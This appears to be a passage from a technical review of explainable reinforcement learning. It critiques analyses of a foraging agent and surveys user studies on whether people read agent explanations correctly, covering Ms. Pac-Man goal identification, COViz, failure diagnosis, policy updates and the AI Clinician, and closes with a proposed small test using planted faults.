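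To find out what guided the returns, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a regression to 7,978 observations from five agents. Each observation was a patch of food that the agent chose or did not choose. They dated each choice to 50 steps before the agent ate there. In the next table, an odds ratio above 1 means a higher value made the choice more likely.

| Property of the patch | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
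|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | 0.55 |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 | 1.70 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| Predators met there | −0.093 | 0.91 |
| Past rate of eating there | −0.080 | 0.92 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | 0.94 |
| Past rate of drinking there | 0.007 | 1.01 |

All of these except drinking are statistically significant. The paper's caption reports a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent more time, but the coefficient is negative, which would mean a mild tendency to avoid them.

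With so many observations, even weak relationships can be statistically significant, and this regression predicts individual choices poorly. Its log-likelihood corresponds to a typical probability of about 53% for the correct answer, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The regression supports the claim that these properties are related to the agent's choices, but not that they explain most of those choices.

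The two strongest relationships also have simpler explanations. The regression doesn't include distance, and a recently visited patch is usually close by, so the agent may just be going to the nearest food. The number of cows could predict the choices of even a randomly wandering agent, because a patch counts as chosen only if the agent later eats there, and it is more likely to eat where there are more cows. Fitting the same regression to a random walker, and to a simple program that always heads for the nearest known food, would show how much of the pattern requires memory or weighing risks.

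Simmons-Edler and colleagues also used a linear decoder to estimate, from the 512 numbers in the network's memory, how far and in which direction the agent had moved, or would move, over a given number of steps. They trained the decoder on the first three quarters of each episode, and it did better than chance on the last quarter, up to 50–100 steps into the past and the future. They interpret this as evidence of long-range memory and planning.

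However, these agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to the start. Without this extra objective, position decoding fell to chance. The agents then did worse in large worlds, but their paths looked much the same. The position code therefore came largely from the extra objective rather than from the survival reward alone. The position code also can't be necessary for the pattern that first suggested a remembered map.

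Decoding future movement from the agent's memory is also weak evidence of planning because the agent's current position predicts its future movement even if it plans nothing. An agent at the eastern edge of the world can only move west, and an agent that often returns to its starting point will usually move back towards it. Predictions from the memory would have to beat a fairer baseline that uses the agent's current position and last few moves. If they did, researchers could edit the memory to represent a different position or route, as in the Sokoban experiment, to test whether the agent uses it to decide where to go.

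## Whether people read these displays correctly

Readers can misunderstand an agent even when the plot of its behaviour is accurate. Checking for this requires a user study, but Towers, Du and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included one. Their own study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), is one of the most informative so far.

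### Questions with a right answer

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue for measuring what people can do with an explanation. They suggest tasks such as predicting the agent's next action and naming its goal. Other researchers have asked people to find the cause of a failure or choose the better of two agents.

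| Task | Source of the right answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | The agent's policy | Often easy to guess |
| Name the goal | The reward used in training | Needs several agents with different rewards |
| Find the cause of a failure | A fault that the experimenter planted | Real faults may be harder to find |
| Choose the better agent | Average returns | Guessing is right half the time |

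A time strip that includes the agent's action already shows the answer to the next-action question, so the test has to use new states. In *RACCER* (2023), people first studied ten states with explanations, then predicted the agent's action in ten states without them. People can also predict a competent agent's moves without a display. Anyone who knows the rewards in the six-cell grid would expect the agent to go right from D, so the test should include states where the agent departs from the ideal policy.

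A display that helps with one task may not help with another. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues split 124 people into four groups, which saw saliency maps, bars of expected reward, both or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. But *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that in some situations, people who saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than everyone else.

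### Satisfaction and trust ratings

Many studies ask people how well they understood. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, assessed its explanations by asking participants whether they agreed, among other things, that they could anticipate the agents' next moves. Their answers measure how able they felt, but testing whether they could anticipate the moves would have required asking them to predict some.

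*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested a display called COViz, which plays out the agent's chosen action and its second choice side by side. After watching a simulated car on a highway, 115 people judged which of two rewards, such as speed or changing lanes, the agent prioritised.

| Display | Correct answers | Satisfaction, out of 7 |
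|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | 5.4 |
| COViz | 42% | 4.9 |
| Bars of expected reward | 45% | 5.06 |
| COViz and bars | 64% | 5.29 |

Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly, so they would not have shown which display worked. In a second study, 49 people used all three explanations. They again did best with the combination, at 63%, but 26 of them ranked it last.

Amitai and colleagues describe accuracies of 42% and 45% as better than random but don't give the chance rate. If the question had only two possible answers, guessing would score 50%.

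### Naming the goal in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The first received 1 for each dot it ate, and the second received 1 for each energy pill or ghost. (Eating a pill turns the ghosts blue and makes them edible for a while.) The third received 0.5 for every step it survived, and the fourth lost 0.5 for every step, which rewarded it for dying quickly.

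The study showed 100 participants game positions with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked them which of the four goals the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gives 400 answers per kind. Guessing would score 25%.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
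| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People clearly did better than guessing on all four goals only when they watched the videos. When shown expected rewards, they were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to die, but averaged only about 30% on the other three. The agent whose goal was to die was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it.

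People given the description of the next action also did well on one goal, answering 46.5% of the survival questions correctly. But they answered "survive" 36% of the time overall, and someone guessing at that rate with no information about the agent would get 36% of the survival questions right.

Even with videos, people confused agents whose goals led to similar behaviour. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one hunting pills and ghosts about as often as they identified it correctly. Of 100 answers about the agent whose goal was to die, 45 were right, 28 named pills and ghosts as its goal, and 21 named survival. An agent that runs at ghosts to get killed can look like one that runs at them to eat them. Showing positions where the ghosts aren't edible would distinguish the two, so choosing better positions might help as much as improving the display.

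With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, networks rely on different parts of the screen than people expect. A reader can then misidentify the goal even when the map highlights the right objects, as could easily happen with the maps of the Pong agents.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers and got 38% of those right, compared with 31% of the rest. For the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, but for descriptions of the next action, only 21% of the "very confident" answers were right. Participants' ratings of whole explanations were also a poor guide to accuracy. They rated the expected rewards as the hardest to understand, although their answers for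 these were the second most accurate, and rated the descriptions almost as highly as the videos.

The ranking of the four displays is less certain than the weakness of the ratings. Towers helped develop the two most accurate displays. Both are also designed to show the agent's future, which suits a question about goals. The other two explain a single action, so they might do better on a different task. The survey also had no attention checks after its opening questions, and some participants said it was confusing.

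### Finding the cause of a failure

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a kitchen that never changed during training. They then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded the agents failing.

A world model is a network that predicts the result of an action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse model, which works backwards from an action and its result to the situation before it. For each point in the recording, they took the action that would have led to success and used the models to generate a picture of the scene in which the agent would have chosen it.

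All 70 participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it, and 37 also saw the generated pictures. Everyone picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (6%) of being right.

| Planted change | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
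| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the pictures were clearly more accurate and took no longer to answer. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, so here the ratings improved along with accuracy.

It is less clear that the reverse model produced this result. The agents were trained only in the unaltered kitchen, so a picture of the expected state closely resembles that kitchen, and people can find the problem by spotting the difference. Giving the control group an ordinary picture of the original kitchen would have tested this. The agents were also deliberately brittle, and a failure in a varied environment may not be caused by a single missing object.

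People can also look for a fault in the agent. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), non-experts had to say which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent couldn't see its own ship. The share who identified it rose from 57%, near chance, to 90% with explanations that showed how the game would have to differ for the agent to act differently.

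### Choosing the better agent

The DISAGREEMENTS study found that showing two agents acting from the same state helped people pick the better one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, applied the idea to an agent before and after an update. Their 280 participants corrected an agent in a small grid world, then decided whether to keep each update. Some saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Others saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

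When an update had made the agent worse on average over 18 boards, people who saw the familiar board made the right choice 42.0% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because people assume that their corrections help. People who saw the board of greatest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Satisfaction was almost the same in both groups.

Accepting every update is a better baseline than a coin toss, because 65% of updates improved the average score in a control group that received them all automatically. Someone who accepted every update would therefore look fairly skilled overall while failing to reject any harmful ones.

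The size of the difference between agents matters too. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made weaker copies of an agent for a game like tic-tac-toe by adding random noise to its network. A tournament established the true order of six agents. Ten people then ranked them after watching games with plots of how the agents scored each move. On average, they put 2.9 of the six agents in the right place, compared with 1 for a random order. The best and worst agents were the easiest to place, and the two in the middle were the hardest. The study had no group without the plots, so watching the games alone may have been enough to rank the agents this well.

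### Clinicians and the AI Clinician

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician, the disputed sepsis agent, and tested how 24 intensive care clinicians used its advice. Their interface, the AI Clinician Explorer, plots a patient's measurements and treatments over time. Each clinician chose treatments for four real cases while thinking aloud. The first case came with no advice, and the second came with a recommendation in words. The third added a chart of the measurements that had most influenced the agent's assessment of the patient. The fourth replaced that chart with alternative treatments and their estimated values.

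Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than when it came in words alone. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time however the interface presented the advice. Without the advice, they chose the same treatment 33% of the time, a difference of two out of the 24 decisions in each condition.

The recordings help explain why agreement changed so little. Seven clinicians ignored the advice, and twelve followed only parts of it, for example by giving the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by delaying one of them. Some objected to the doses, which the agent chose from coarse dose levels. One compared 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Many wanted to examine the patient, which would have given them information the agent lacked.

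The conditions always came in the same order, so the higher ratings could partly reflect growing familiarity. A bigger limitation is that nobody knows the right treatments. In two of the four cases, the advice matched what most senior physicians chose without it, so agreement in those cases is little evidence that the advice influenced anyone. In the other two, more agreement could have meant worse care. The study shows how clinicians respond to the display but can't show whether they read it correctly.

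### The missing test of an ideal action

None of these studies showed people an agent's action beside an optimal one and checked what they concluded. COViz comes closest, but it pairs the agent's action with the agent's own second choice, which may be no better than the first. Singh and colleagues used the optimal route only to choose one of their four snapshots. PolicyExplainer's evaluation labelled whatever the agent preferred as "optimal".

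In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people watched a robot and then predicted its optimal path in six new environments. The robot was meant to demonstrate ideal behaviour, so participants had no gap between its behaviour and the ideal to interpret. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez studied explanations that refer to a policy the reader already knows in *(when) Are Contrastive Explanations Of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022). They point out that looking back at that policy takes effort.

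It is still unclear whether readers of such a plot treat every mismatch as a mistake, even when the two actions are equally good or the agent responded sensibly to missing information. They may also trust the reference policy more than they should because of its label.

### A small test with planted faults

Anyone who builds such a display can test it with little effort. A first trial needs only the six-cell grid and four agents whose behaviour is known in advance. Readers see time strips from two layouts, the training grid and the one with the exits swapped, and choose one of four diagnoses.

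| Planted behaviour | Training grid | Exits swapped | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with γ = 0.4 | Takes the small exit | Takes the large exit | Too impatient |
| Heads for the top right corner | Takes the large exit | Takes the small exit | Wrong goal |
| Often pushes against the wall in D | Takes the large exit, late | Takes the large exit, late | Wastes moves |
| Goes through F where the reference goes through B | Takes the large exit | Takes the large exit | Nothing wrong |

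The last agent, which has no fault, tests whether readers mistake a tie for an error. Without it, a reader who always reported a fault would always be right that there was one. Each diagnosis should be correct equally often, so that a reader who always gives the same answer scores no more than the 25% expected from guessing.

One group should see the agent's actions beside the optimal ones, and another should see the agent's actions alone. The second group's score is a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing, because people may find some faults without help. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan a benchmark with a similar control, in which a language model repairs deliberately broken agents with or without an explanation. In some trials, they also plan to tell the model what is wrong. In a test with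 people, telling a third group the fault in plain words would show whether the answer options are clear.

If 20 people each answer one question, at least 9 have to be right to make guessing an unlikely explanation, since guessing would produce that many correct answers only 4% of the time. Comparing two groups takes more people. Each group needs about 25 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Singh and colleagues found, or about 60 if 35% of one group and 60% of the other answer correctly.

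If people see both displays, half should see each one first, as in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which also used attention checks. The second display should come with new examples so that people can't reuse earlier answers. It is worth asking people how confident they are in each answer and reporting accuracy at each confidence level, because a display that makes people more confident in wrong answers can do more harm than no display.

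A grid this small can expose a confusing display, but a display that works on it may not work on a real system. The next trial should use the display's real environment and intended readers, with faults of several sizes to test how small a fault people can still find. Adding different amounts of noise to a trained network, as Dodge and colleagues did, is an easy way to create these faults.
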